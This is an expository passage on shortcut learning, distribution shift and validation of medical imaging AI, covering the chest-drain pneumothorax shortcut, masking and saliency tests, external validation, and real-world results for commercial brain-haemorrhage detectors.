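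Many shortcuts are traces of what a doctor already suspected or did. *Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Segmentation* (2024) lists ink circles and rulers around suspicious moles, and measuring marks on ultrasound images. It also lists blur on brain MRI from patients whose tremor stops them lying still. Other shortcuts are invisible to people, as *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) points out, so inspecting the images is not enough.

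### Early experiments on chest X-rays

In *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a hospital network in Indiana. They trained models to detect pneumonia on NIH images, on Mount Sinai images and on both, then compared each model's AUC on new patients from the same source with its AUC elsewhere. AUC was significantly lower at outside hospitals in three of five comparisons. The other two comparisons used test images from Indiana, where only 39 X-rays showed pneumonia, so they could easily have missed a moderate drop.

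The network trained on both sources had an AUC of 0.931 on their combined test set, but 0.805 on the Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 on the NIH patients alone. Pneumonia labels were far more common at Mount Sinai than at NIH (34.2% against 1.2%), and ranking patients only by hospital gave an AUC of 0.861. The network therefore probably achieved much of its combined AUC by telling the hospitals apart, which a separate network could do for more than 99.9% of images from the two sources.

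The hospitals also differed in their patients and in how they labelled pneumonia, so the drops alone don't prove that a shortcut caused them. In a further experiment that gives stronger evidence, the researchers built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each source and with 5% pneumonia overall, and varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two sources.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC, same two sources | AUC, Indiana |
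|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

As the sources became more unequal, the networks did better at the hospitals they had trained on and worse in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise, but a shortcut would produce this pattern. A developer who tested only at the training hospitals would have chosen the network that did worst in Indiana.

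During the pandemic, many developers took COVID-19 images from one collection and images of other pneumonias from an older one, so a model could predict the label by recognizing the collection. *Deep Learning Models May Spuriously Classify Covid-19 from X-ray Images* (Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues, 2021) reports an AUC of 0.997 with data combined this way, which the team found suspicious because radiologists struggle with the same task. They retrained with COVID-19 images from a German source and pneumonia images from the NIH. The AUC was 1.00 on 30 held-out images from those sources and 0.38, worse than guessing, on images from other sources. When both classes came from the Valencia region of Spain, the corresponding AUCs were 0.96 and 0.63, so using a single health system helped but didn't solve the problem. Cropping every image to the lungs, which the team had done to remove lettering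 at the edges, didn't solve it either.

A patient's physical traits can also serve as a shortcut. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, studied 1,296 patients with acute respiratory failure. Networks given only the X-ray identified sex with an AUC of 0.96, a body mass index of 30 or more with an AUC of 0.91 and, much less reliably, race with an AUC of 0.66. The AUC for age was 0.72 in these patients and at least 0.90 in two larger public datasets.

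The team then trained networks to detect heart failure on data in which one of these traits matched the diagnosis perfectly, and tested them on 111 patients in whom it did not. With sex as the matching trait, the AUC was 0.66, compared with 0.81 after training on data without the match. The drop shows that networks can rely on a shortcut, but because no hospital would produce a perfect match, it doesn't measure how much performance they typically lose by doing so. With pacemakers as the matching trait, there was no measurable drop, though few patients had one.

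### Treated patients and hidden stratification

A pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, which makes the lung collapse. Doctors treat it by inserting a tube called a chest drain, then take more X-rays to check on the patient. Hospital X-ray collections therefore include many images of pneumothoraces that doctors have already treated.

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a network that detected pneumothorax with an AUC of 0.87. A radiologist reviewing its errors noticed that many of the patients it missed had no chest drain, a treatment for pneumothorax. When she labelled the test set for drains, 80% of the pneumothorax cases had one. The AUC was 0.94 for those cases and 0.77 for the rest. The network therefore did worse on the patients who most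 needed a diagnosis, since an untreated pneumothorax can be fatal.

*Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues, 2022) found the same pattern with a different training dataset. The model's AUC was 0.85 with drains and 0.77 without. On NIH images, which were not used in training, it was 0.81 with drains and 0.66 without. External validation would have shown a lower overall score but not the cause, because doctors at every hospital use drains.

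Hidden stratification is poor performance on an unlabelled subtype that a good average conceals. It can happen without any shortcut, when a subtype is rare or hard to see. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tested a hip-fracture network with an AUC of 0.994. Its sensitivity was 98.1% overall but 90.0% for the 38 subtle fractures, which a tired doctor is also likely to miss. The low sensitivity for isolated subdural bleeds in the Geneva test is the same kind of problem. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports this problem in newer models that process both images and text, where good average accuracy hid failure on whole diagnoses.

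### Predicting the hospital or scanner from the image

A tester who suspects that a scan's source is a shortcut can train a second classifier to predict the source from either the image or the diagnostic model's internal features. If this classifier does no better than chance, the source is unlikely to be an easy shortcut, but the classifier usually does far better. Zech and colleagues could separate emergency X-rays from ward X-rays at Mount Sinai with 100% accuracy. They discovered why only when they looked through the images by hand. The two departments used equipment from different manufacturers, and the emergency images were stored with black and white reversed.

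Newer models also carry traces of the scanner. *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026) examined 11 networks that turn photographs of blood cells into features for other software to use. From those features, a simple classifier identified which of four scanners took the photograph 99.7% of the time on average, but identified the type of white cell only 89.1% of the time.

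The review *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) stresses that a high score proves only that the shortcut is available, not that the model relies on it. Almost every scanner leaves traces, so almost every model would fail if judged by this test alone. Calculating the AUC separately for each source is more informative. If the bleed detector has an AUC of 0.92 on all scans together but 0.88 on each scanner alone, some of the 0.92 comes from telling the scanners apart. Neither the test nor the separate AUCs would reveal a shortcut that occurs at every source, such as a drain, or one that nobody thought to label.

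### Masking the relevant anatomy

If a model relies on signs of the disease, hiding the part of the body where the disease would appear should reduce its AUC to about 0.5. In *Mask of truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) tested this on a Spanish collection of chest X-rays. They blacked out the lungs, either along their outline or with a rectangle, and also made versions showing only the lungs. The rectangle hides the shape of the lungs, which is still visible when they are blacked out along their outline.

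Networks trained and tested on images with the rectangle over the lungs blacked out still had an AUC of at least 0.74 for pneumonia. A baseline that used only the patient's birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray beam reached 0.60. The team then showed masked images to a radiology resident with five years' experience. The resident found 2 of the 35 instances of the conditions in the images with the lungs hidden, and one of those was an enlarged heart, which was still visible. The networks were using something a doctor would not recognise as disease, and it did not generalise to X-rays from the NIH, where networks trained without lungs had AUCs between 0.51 and 0.63.

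For the bleed detector, the equivalent test is to black out everything inside the skull. An AUC well above 0.5 would mean the score can depend on something outside it, perhaps the headrest, a breathing tube or a swollen scalp. Someone with clinical knowledge has to interpret the result, since a swollen scalp is real evidence of a blow to the head even though it isn't bleeding in the brain. A fall in AUC is also ambiguous if the model wasn't trained on masked images, because it may just handle them badly.

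Masking the relevant anatomy does not reveal shortcuts that lie within it. Sourget and colleagues also trained networks to detect glaucoma from photographs of the retina, where doctors examine the optic disc. With the disc hidden, the AUC fell to between 0.44 and 0.58, close to chance, so the networks appeared to pass the test. But when the team enlarged the visible area around the disc in the glaucoma images alone, the AUC of a network trained on discs rose to 1.0. The network was apparently sensitive to size, although disc size is not in itself a sign of glaucoma.

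### Balancing, reversing or removing the suspected feature

A tester who suspects a particular shortcut can label it in the test set and compare the model's results for patients with and without it. Suppose 60 of the 200 patients with bleeding have a breathing tube visible on the scan. The model flags 59 of them (98%) and 121 of the other 140 (86%). The model may be using the tube as a shortcut, or patients on a ventilator may have larger bleeds, which are easier to see. Patients with a tube but no bleed help to distinguish these explanations. If the model raises false alerts for 5% of all scans without a bleed but for 30% of those with a tube, bleed size can't be the reason.

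Balancing a test set so that a suspected shortcut is equally common among diseased and healthy patients removes the advantage of relying on it. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) used balancing to explain a gap between men and women in pneumothorax detection. The gap was significant in the original data but not after chest drains were balanced, so the drains probably caused much of it.

A balanced test set can also fail to reveal a shortcut. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, trained a network to detect fluid around the lungs on data in which sex matched the diagnosis in 95% of images. Its AUC was 0.79 on both the original test set and a balanced one, but 0.46 on a test set with the match reversed. A reversed set is a stress test, so its score doesn't predict performance in a clinic, but here only that set exposed the shortcut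 through a drop in AUC.

These comparisons need accurate labels for the suspected feature, and labelling by hand is slow. *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026) describes an automatic drain detector with 100% sensitivity and 97.1% accuracy on its test set. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) inspected five X-rays and found that another detector had missed a drain in three of them. Five images are too few to estimate the error rate, but a tester should check a random sample by eye before trusting automatic labels.

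Removing the feature is another option. *RoentMod* (2025) presents a tool that edits a real X-ray to add or remove a finding, so testers can compare a model's output before and after. The edit may accidentally alter other things, which would make the comparison less reliable. Developers can also exclude images that contain the feature. *Deep Learning-based Diagnosis and Localization of Pneumothorax on Portable Supine Chest X-ray* left out all X-rays with drains and reported AUCs above 0.94. This removes the drain as a shortcut but leaves the software untested on patients who have one.

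### Sorting the errors by subtype

All of these tests require a suspected shortcut, and an error audit can help find one. Clinicians review the model's misses and false alerts for recurring features, which is how the radiologist found the drains. They also need to classify the cases the model got right, because sensitivity for one type of case depends on how many such cases there were. Suppose 16 of the bleed detector's 20 misses are thin subdural bleeds. If the test set contains 40 such bleeds, the model caught 24 of them (60%), compared with 156 of the other 160 bleeds (97.5%). The confidence interval for the 60% runs from 45% to 74%, so the exact sensitivity is uncertain, but it is clearly lower than for the other bleeds.

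An audit depends on what the auditor notices, and a rare, dangerous subtype may account for only one or two errors. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe two alternatives. Clinicians can list the important subtypes in advance and label them all, which relies less on an auditor's attention but misses any subtype that nobody listed. Software can also group cases by the network's internal features and pick out groups with many errors. In the pneumothorax data, 17% of cases in the high-error group had drains, compared with 84% in the low-error group, a difference that could have helped a reviewer spot the shortcut. On limb X-rays, the same method did not produce useful groups.

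*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) suggests a reason for such failures. Training pushes a network to ignore variations like image noise, so its internal features may not distinguish the noisy images it handles badly from the others. Grouping cases by recorded data such as age or scanner doesn't help if nobody recorded the relevant property.

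### Saliency maps

A saliency map is a coloured overlay marking the parts of an image that most affected the model's output. A gradient map shows how much a slight change in each pixel would change the output. *A Survey on Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Techniques* notes that such a map doesn't distinguish pixels that support a diagnosis from those that count against it. An occlusion map is made by covering one patch of the image at a time and recording how the output changes, which requires running the model many times. Grad-CAM, probably the best known method, combines features from the network's later layers into a coarse map and enlarges it to fit the image.

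Saliency maps can mislead testers who use them to look for shortcuts, because some methods produce much the same picture whatever the model has learned. *Explainability agreement between dermatologists and five visual explanations techniques* warns that these maps often work like edge detectors, which is dangerous for skin cancer because doctors look for melanoma at the edges of a mole. Testers can check a map by replacing the trained model's internal numbers with random ones. If the map barely changes, it was not showing what the model had learned. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020) combined this check with two others: whether the map overlaps the abnormality that experts outlined, and whether a second model trained in the same way yields a similar map.

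Saliency maps can be especially poor for three-dimensional scans. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist rated 150 Grad-CAM maps from a standard 3D network. Only 37 highlighted the slice containing the lesion, and none pointed to its core.

Even an accurate map shows where the model is sensitive, not why. In the glaucoma experiment, the maps correctly highlighted the optic disc, but the network may have been responding to the disc's size. A map also can't show a shortcut spread across the whole image, such as scanner noise. Ben Ahmed and colleagues used Grad-CAM to check whether retraining had stopped their COVID-19 network from relying on shortcuts, but the result was inconclusive.

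Saliency maps don't seem to help doctors much either. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction, and to 88.5% when they also saw a saliency map. Of the decisions they changed because of the explanations, 31% were changed for the worse or otherwise incorrectly.

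Saliency maps are still worth keeping because a map that highlights an unexpected region can point to a possible shortcut with little effort. Sourget and colleagues' maps drew attention to pacemakers, and Zech and colleagues' to a metal marker that technicians place beside the patient. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* used maps to find and then remove several hidden biases in microscope images. Methods also differ in quality. *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging* (2020) found that Grad-CAM responded best to the randomisation check. A suspicious map is a good reason to run a masking or balancing test, but these tests shouldn't be skipped just because a heatmap sits neatly over a bleed, as in the Geneva product.

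### Foundation models and attempts at a cure

Many developers now start from a foundation model, a large network they can adapt to many tasks because it was trained on a broad collection of images, but this broader training has not removed the problem. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) tested several models trained on images paired with text, and all but one detected pneumothorax better on X-rays with drains. The size of the effect varies. Pedersen and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the features of one such model, MedCLIP, and found AUCs of 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without, a much smaller gap than in the older networks.

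Kina and Petersen (2026) ran a harder test in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*. In their training data, 75% of patients with a pneumothorax had a drain, and 75% of patients without a pneumothorax had no drain. They then tested the models on patients who had a pneumothorax but no drain, or a drain but no pneumothorax. A conventional network had an AUC of 0.23 on these patients. Two foundation models, MedSigLIP and MedImageInsight, did better, with AUCs of 0.58 and 0.64, but both had AUCs of about 0.9 on patients who had both a pneumothorax and a drain, or neither.

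Their remedy is to adjust the scores separately for patients with and without a drain, as if the disease were equally common in both groups. This raised the conventional network's AUC on the difficult patients from 0.23 to 0.73, so the network must have learned some real signs of disease as well. But the adjustment only works if the hospital knows whether each new patient has a drain. For MedImageInsight, the AUC rose to 0.90 on the difficult patients but fell to 0.73 on the easy ones, which looks like overcorrection. This kind of adjustment also normally keeps the order of scores within each group, so it wouldn't help the model pick out untreated pneumothoraces among patients without drains.

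Changing the training data works well when the shortcut is known. Müller and Berens repeated images of the rare combinations of sex and diagnosis, so that sex no longer predicted the diagnosis. On the reversed test set of X-rays, the AUC rose from 0.46 to 0.84. Adding a penalty that separates the features for sex from those for disease raised it only to 0.85, but on retinal scans it raised the AUC from 0.90 to 0.98. Without the repeated images, one such penalty gave an AUC of only 0.49 on the X-rays.

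More detailed labels may help a model avoid a shortcut even when nobody knows what the shortcut is. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Annotation Granularity for Overcoming Shortcuts in Deep Learning-based Radiograph Diagnosis*, trained one network with a yes-or-no label for each X-ray and another with boxes that radiologists had drawn around each abnormality. For fractures, the yes-or-no network had an AUC of 0.93 on internal data but only 0.51 and 0.55 on two outside collections, where the network trained with boxes had 0.67 and 0.78. An AUC of 0.67 is still poor, and the boxes may not explain all of the improvement, because the second network also had a different design and used larger images.

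Removing a suspected shortcut can also remove useful information. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* describes a successful case in pathology, where an adjustment cut the AUC for identifying the hospital from 0.948 to 0.579 but the AUC for the disease only from 0.982 to 0.961. However, the review warns that scanner and hospital can be linked to a disease's severity or visibility, so a model forced to ignore them may lose real information. In the head-CT example, patients on the resuscitation-room scanner are more likely to be bleeding. Whether the model should use that fact depends on whether it will hold where the hospital plans to use the software, and on what happens to a patient with a slow bleed on the other scanner.

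## Testing at other hospitals, on other scanners and in later years

A bleed detector that relies partly on recognising the resuscitation-room scanner loses that cue at a hospital with only one scanner. A model with no shortcuts can also do worse there, because the images, patients and doctors' labels may all differ from those in the development data. Any such difference is called a distribution shift. Developers can measure its effects through external validation, which tests the model on patients from institutions that supplied no development data, and temporal validation, which tests it on patients scanned after the last scan in the development data.

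### Four kinds of distribution shift

*Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) classifies shifts by what has changed. In the paper's notation, X is the image, Y is the label and Z is the patient's actual anatomy, which the image only approximates. The table applies this scheme to the bleed detector and merges two of the paper's categories under patient mix.

| What changes | In symbols | Example | Figures that move |
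|---|---|---|---|
| Image appearance | P(X given Z) | A new scanner produces sharper images | Sensitivity and specificity, and AUC if the scores change order |
| Prevalence | P(Y) | A walk-in clinic uses a model built at a trauma centre | Positive predictive value and accuracy |
| Patient mix | P(Z), or P(Z given Y) | Patients are older, or their bleeds are smaller | Sensitivity, specificity and AUC |
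| Definition or labelling | P(Y given X) | One hospital counts old bleeds and another doesn't | Every measured figure, although the model's outputs are the same |

Many papers use the term "covariate shift", which *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) defines as a change in P(X) while P(Y given X) stays the same. The term covers much of the first and third rows.

A change in image appearance can alter a model's sensitivity and specificity without changing its AUC. If a new scanner's sharper images raise every score slightly but keep the scores in the same order, the AUC stays the same. At a fixed threshold, however, the higher scores have the same effect as lowering the threshold, so sensitivity rises and specificity falls.

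A different patient mix can change a model's specificity without changing its sensitivity much. Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, describe a model for detecting neck fractures on CT. In older trauma patients, its sensitivity was 86%, almost the same as in earlier testing, but its specificity was 70%, down from 94%. Only 50 of the older patients had no fracture, so the confidence interval for specificity is wide (56% to 81%), but even its upper end is well below 94%.

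Changing the definition of a positive case can change a model's measured performance even when its outputs stay the same. If a second hospital also counts 50 old bleeds as positive, and the model flags 20 of them, its sensitivity drops from 180/200 (90%) to 200/250 (80%).

The remedy depends on what has changed. If only the prevalence has changed and the hospital knows the new prevalence, developers can rescale the model's outputs. They can reduce differences in image appearance by converting scans to a common resolution and brightness range. Castro and colleagues see no clear solution for a changed definition except relabelling, and they think a change in how the disease looks cannot be corrected without strong assumptions.

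*Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) points out that a change in prevalence and a change in image appearance can have similar effects on a model's outputs, so it's easy to apply the wrong remedy. Suppose the share of scans that the bleed detector flags rises from 6.7% to 12%. Prevalence may have risen from 2% to about 8%, or specificity may have fallen from 95% to about 90%. About 62% of the alerts would be correct in the first case, but only 15% in the second, so a radiologist could tell which had happened by checking 50 flagged scans.

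Real shifts usually involve several changes at once. *Robust and Efficient Medical Imaging with Self-Supervision* (2022) used skin images from US clinics for development and images from Australia and New Zealand for testing. The two sets differed in equipment, patients, the prevalence of each disease and season.

### Running an external test

Patients, scanners and other conditions often change together from one hospital to another, so testers learn most from sites that differ from the development hospital in known ways. One site could have the same scanner model but older patients, and another could have similar patients but a scanner from a different manufacturer. If performance falls only at the first site, the difference in patients is the more likely cause. Testing at a partner hospital chosen for convenience, with no record of how it differs, can show that performance fell but not why.

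The team should freeze the model and its threshold before seeing any external results. If the team picks a new threshold for each site, it is testing a different system at each one. A hospital that wants its own threshold needs to choose it using a set of local scans separate from the test scans.

Each site's results should have their own row. Suppose the model catches 93 of 100 bleeds at the first site, 73 of 80 at the second and 12 of 20 at the third. The combined sensitivity is 89%, close to the 90% at the home hospital, but sensitivity at the third site is only 60%. The confidence interval for that site, 39% to 78%, excludes the 85% that the maker promised.

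Testing on later years follows the same rules. If the development data end in 2022, the team runs the frozen model on scans from 2023, 2024 and 2025 and reports each year separately. *Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* (2026), a narrative review, lists changes over such a period in scanners, software, scanning protocols, treatments and patients. If sensitivity were 90%, 89% and 82% in those three years, the average of 87% would hide the drop in 2025. After a drop like that, the team should check the hospital's purchase and protocol records.

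### Underspecification and stress tests

Two models with equal test scores can behave very differently on images from another hospital, scanner or year. Training starts from random weights, and many different final weights fit the training data equally well, so the data don't determine which ones training reaches. This problem is known as underspecification. For example, one model might depend mostly on how bright the blood is and another on how sharp its edge is. These features occur together on the scanner used for training, so a test set from that scanner can't distinguish the models. On a scanner that produces smoother images, the second model may start missing bleeds.

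A team could train the bleed detector five times, changing only the random seed, and get a sensitivity of about 90% each time at its own hospital but anywhere from 72% to 89% on a new scanner. Cao and colleagues saw something similar with their heart-ultrasound design, which collapsed severely in only one of three training runs. A validation result therefore applies only to the trained model that was tested, and retraining the same design on the same data creates a new model that needs its own test. If the team uses the external scans to pick the best of the five models, it needs scans from another hospital for the final test.

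Stress tests can find such differences with less effort. The tester alters existing scans to imitate a change that might occur in practice, then compares the model's outputs before and after. Because the patient is the same, any difference in the output must come from the alteration.

For a head CT, a lower radiation dose is an obvious change to simulate. Noise is proportional to one over the square root of the dose, so halving the dose multiplies the noise by about 1.4. If pixel values in uniform tissue normally have a standard deviation of 5 units, adding independent noise with the same standard deviation simulates half the dose, because the total becomes √(5² + 5²), or about 7.1. Adding noise to the finished image is only an approximation, though, because real CT noise has a texture that depends on how the scanner reconstructs the image. Adding it to the scanner's raw measurements gives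 a better simulation.

Differences in slice thickness can also affect a model's performance. In a 5-millimetre slice, a 2-millimetre layer of blood lying parallel to the slice fills only 40% of its depth. If blood measures 65 Hounsfield units and the brain tissue filling the rest measures 35, the pixel shows 0.4 × 65 + 0.6 × 35, or 47. A model developed on thin slices may not recognise this as blood.

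Stress tests can reveal weaknesses that external validation misses. AuntMinnie's *New study questions reliability of bone age AI* covers work at the University of Maryland on a model that estimates a child's skeletal age from an X-ray. The model did well on external data, but its predictions became inconsistent after simple image changes of the kind that occur in clinics, and some of the errors were clinically significant.

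Changes in noise and contrast are easy to simulate, but differences between patients are much harder. *RadEdit* (2023) uses a generative image model to edit scans so that they imitate changes in equipment, in the patient population or in how a disease appears. A model may respond differently to these edited scans than to scans of real patients, so good results on them don't replace an external test. If the model does badly on one type of edit, that is a reason to collect real scans of that kind.

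### An FDA-cleared haemorrhage model at Emory

A conference abstract by Chavoshi, Mansuri and colleagues (2025), *Real-World Performance Evaluation of a Commercial Deep Learning Model for Intracranial Hemorrhage*, reported the first results from Emory University's test of a commercial haemorrhage model. They used a year of head CTs that the software had already processed. After they excluded uncertain cases and bleeds after surgery, 48,208 scans remained, 3,136 of them with bleeding. The model's sensitivity was 81.5% and its specificity 97.4%, compared with 93.6% and 92.3% in its FDA clearance.

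| Bleeds | Sensitivity |
|---|---|
| Larger than 10 mm | 95.9% |
| Small | 75.2% |
| In several compartments of the head | 93.6% |
| In a single compartment | 77.8% |
| Acute | 86.8% |
| Subacute | 69.2% |
| Chronic | 66.8% |

The full study appeared in *npj Digital Medicine* in December 2025 and covered 101,944 scans of 74,142 patients at 17 hospitals. *Real‑world validation still matters for imaging AI* (Willemink, 2026), a post for the imaging-data company Segmed, summarizes the main results. Specificity was 97.6%. Sensitivity again dropped for bleeds that were small, confined to one compartment, or subacute or chronic, and it was only 72.2% among outpatients. Willemink suspects that the maker trained the model mostly on acute emergency cases, but outsiders can't check this because the maker hasn't disclosed its training data.

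Some of these misses matter more than others for triage. A chronic bleed in an outpatient can often wait, while a small acute one may grow within hours. A hospital that used the software only in its emergency department would also have little reason to worry about the outpatient figure. The danger is that a hospital buys the software because of the 93.6% figure and then uses it on every head CT.

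The model had lower sensitivity and higher specificity than in the clearance data. A stricter threshold would also produce this pattern, so part of the difference could come from a different software setting or version, and part from the mix of bleeds.

The labels are a weaker point. GPT-4o, a language model, extracted them from radiology reports, and the team measured its accuracy on 100 reports that senior radiologists had labelled. Its sensitivity was 96% and its specificity 97%, so labelling errors could still distort the results, as in the earlier example of labels extracted from reports. If GPT-4o had wrongly marked 1% of the bleed-free scans as bleeds, about 450 of the 3,136 scans labelled as bleeds would show no bleed, and the software's sensitivity for real bleeds would be about 95%.

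The true error rate is unknown, and the team added manual adjudication for the full study, so the 81.5% may be roughly right. The pattern across types of bleed is easier to trust than the overall figure. Many of the bleeds missed in Geneva were also thin. In Denmark, where two neuroradiologists labelled every scan, the software missed eight bleeds, seven of which were small, at most about 6 millimetres.

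### Why pooled and local figures differ

The Danish test of RAPID ICH, another commercial product, found a lower specificity (74%) than Emory's. Antulov and colleagues examined the 203 false alerts. The software had apparently flagged thickened membranes as blood in 71 scans and harmless calcium deposits in the choroid plexus (tissue that makes the brain's fluid) in 58. Such deposits become more common with age, and the median patient was 67. This looks like a shift in patient mix, but the country, period and equipment had changed too. The maker had trained the software on American and Australian scans from 2008 to 2018, while the Danish scans came from 2021 and a single scanner.

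According to the FDA clearance, the same version had a sensitivity of 89.9% and a specificity of 94.3%. In the Danish test, sensitivity was 87.3%, but with only 63 bleeds the confidence interval runs from 76.5% to 94.4%, so the test doesn't show that sensitivity fell. Specificity was clearly lower, with an interval of 70.8% to 77.1%. By the time the results appeared in January 2026, the maker was selling version 3.0, whose clearance lists a sensitivity of 96.8% and a specificity of 100%. The Danish hospital couldn't run both versions side by side. *Diagnostic performance and confidence of an optimized deep-learning algorithm* (Tombach, Krompaß and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of another model on the same scans in Würzburg, which is the fairest way to test an update.

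*Revolutionizing Intracranial Hemorrhage Diagnosis* tested a third product, Viz.ai ICH, on 4,203 consecutive scans at a Florida hospital. The table lists these results beside those from the October 2026 meta-analysis by Alexopoulos and colleagues.

| Test | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-analysis, all 51 studies | 94.5% | 95.3% |
| Meta-analysis, FDA-cleared products | 90.7% | 95.8% |
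| Danish hospital | 87.3% | 74% |
| Florida hospital | 85% | 98% |
| Geneva | 84% | 94.4% |
| Emory, 2025 abstract | 81.5% | 97.4% |
| US teleradiology practice | 75.6% | 92.1% |

All five local sensitivities are below both pooled figures. One reason is which scans the pooled studies used. Alexopoulos and colleagues excluded studies of chronic, incidental, follow-up and post-operative scans, and chronic bleeds are among those that the Emory model missed most. Of the 39 studies they found that used public test data, 36 relied on the same collection, which came from a competition. The products that hospitals can buy also did less well than the research models, and the 94.5% combines the two. (Another meta-analysis, *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection*, puts commercial products at 89.9%.)

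The mix of bleed sizes alone can make a large difference to sensitivity. The Emory figures imply that about 70% of the bleeds there were small. If only 30% were small at another hospital, and the model did as well on each size as it did at Emory, its sensitivity would be 0.3 × 75.2% + 0.7 × 95.9%, or 89.7%, which is eight points higher than at Emory.

The narrow interval around the pooled sensitivity of 94.5% (92.4% to 96.0%) can also mislead a buyer, because it describes the uncertainty about the average across studies. Sensitivity varies far more between individual hospitals, so it could still be 82% at the next one.

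Exclusions explain only some of the Danish false alerts. Tumours and the after-effects of surgery caused just 24 of them, and without those 24, specificity would still have been about 76%.

### How often developers test externally, and how much performance falls

External tests used to be rare. AuntMinnie's *Most radiology AI studies lack proper validation* describes a 2019 South Korean review in which only 6% of studies tested on external data. More recent reviews give higher figures for particular fields, though they select their studies differently. Lundström-Imanov and Günalp (2026), in *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification*, found external tests in 27 of 78 studies (35%), with a median fall in accuracy of 6.4 percentage points. They included only studies that also examined explanations or uncertainty, and researchers who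 do so may be more careful than most.

An external test set can still be unrepresentative. *Systematic Review of Artificial Intelligence for Abnormality Detection in High-volume Neuroimaging* assessed the full text of 5,734 papers on brain scans. It excluded 1,239 studies because their test data did not represent clinical practice and 218 because they had tested only internally. Only 16 studies met all the criteria.

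*External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) compared internal and external results for 86 algorithms. Performance was lower externally for 70 (81%). It fell by at least 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1, for 42 (49%) and by at least 0.10 for 21 (24%).

Chance alone would make about half of the algorithms score lower on a second test set, so the 81% is less dramatic than it sounds. External sets were also typically smaller, which makes chance differences larger. The 24% is more worrying. Yu and colleagues could not pool the results because the studies used different measures, and they searched only one database, up to April 2021. Developers may also have left disappointing external tests unpublished, in which case the true drops in performance are larger.

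Some external test sets are easier than the internal ones. In *Most imaging AI algorithms perform unimpressively in external validation exercises*, Pearson mentions a public collection of breast ultrasound images that contained very straightforward examples. If a model performs better on external data than on internal data, readers should check how the cases were chosen.

A newer review by Suleman and colleagues reports a median fall in AUC of about 0.03, but it doesn't settle the matter because it included only six studies and its table lists a study of nasopharyngeal MRI as one of prostate cancer.

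Yu and colleagues found no study feature associated with the size of the fall in performance. A hospital therefore can't tell from a model's published design how well the model will perform there.

### The same model on different computers

The same model can also give different outputs for the same scan on different computers, because computers round the results of arithmetic and the order of operations affects the rounding. With four significant digits, adding 0.4 to 1,000 twice gives 1,000, because each sum is rounded down. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and then 1,000.8, which rounds to 1,001. Software that splits a model across several processors changes the order of millions of additions. The differences are usually tiny, but they can move a score of 0.5001 below a threshold of 0.5.

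Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment*, compared medical models on a standard single-processor set-up with the same models split across two or four processors. In one case, the model correctly labelled an image as an abdominal CT on a single processor but labelled it a chest X-ray when split across two.

For each image, Wang and colleagues used a program to search for a very small change to the pixels that left the single-processor answer correct but made the other one wrong. The search succeeded for 21% to 43% of images with models that take only images, and for 32% to 98% with models that take images and text. Because the changes were deliberately sought, these rates are a poor guide to how often ordinary scans would be affected. The team measured disagreement on unaltered inputs only for text questions put to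 one language model. About a quarter of its answers differed on one set of questions and 46% on another, though the differing answers weren't necessarily wrong.

Running the most sensitive parts of the models at higher numerical precision cut the average success rate of the search from 56% to 21%. As a precaution, a hospital can run a fixed set of scans on its installed system and compare the scores with those from the validation, especially for scans near the threshold.

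### Whether every hospital must run its own test

Antulov and colleagues consider an evaluation before installation essential, and *Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* reaches the same conclusion for radiology software in general. Each hospital has its own combination of scanners, patients and habits, so software that works at ten hospitals may not work at an eleventh. The results above support this argument. Specificity was 97.4% for one product at Emory and 74% for another in Denmark, although the same regulator had cleared both, and no one could have predicted the difference from the published designs.

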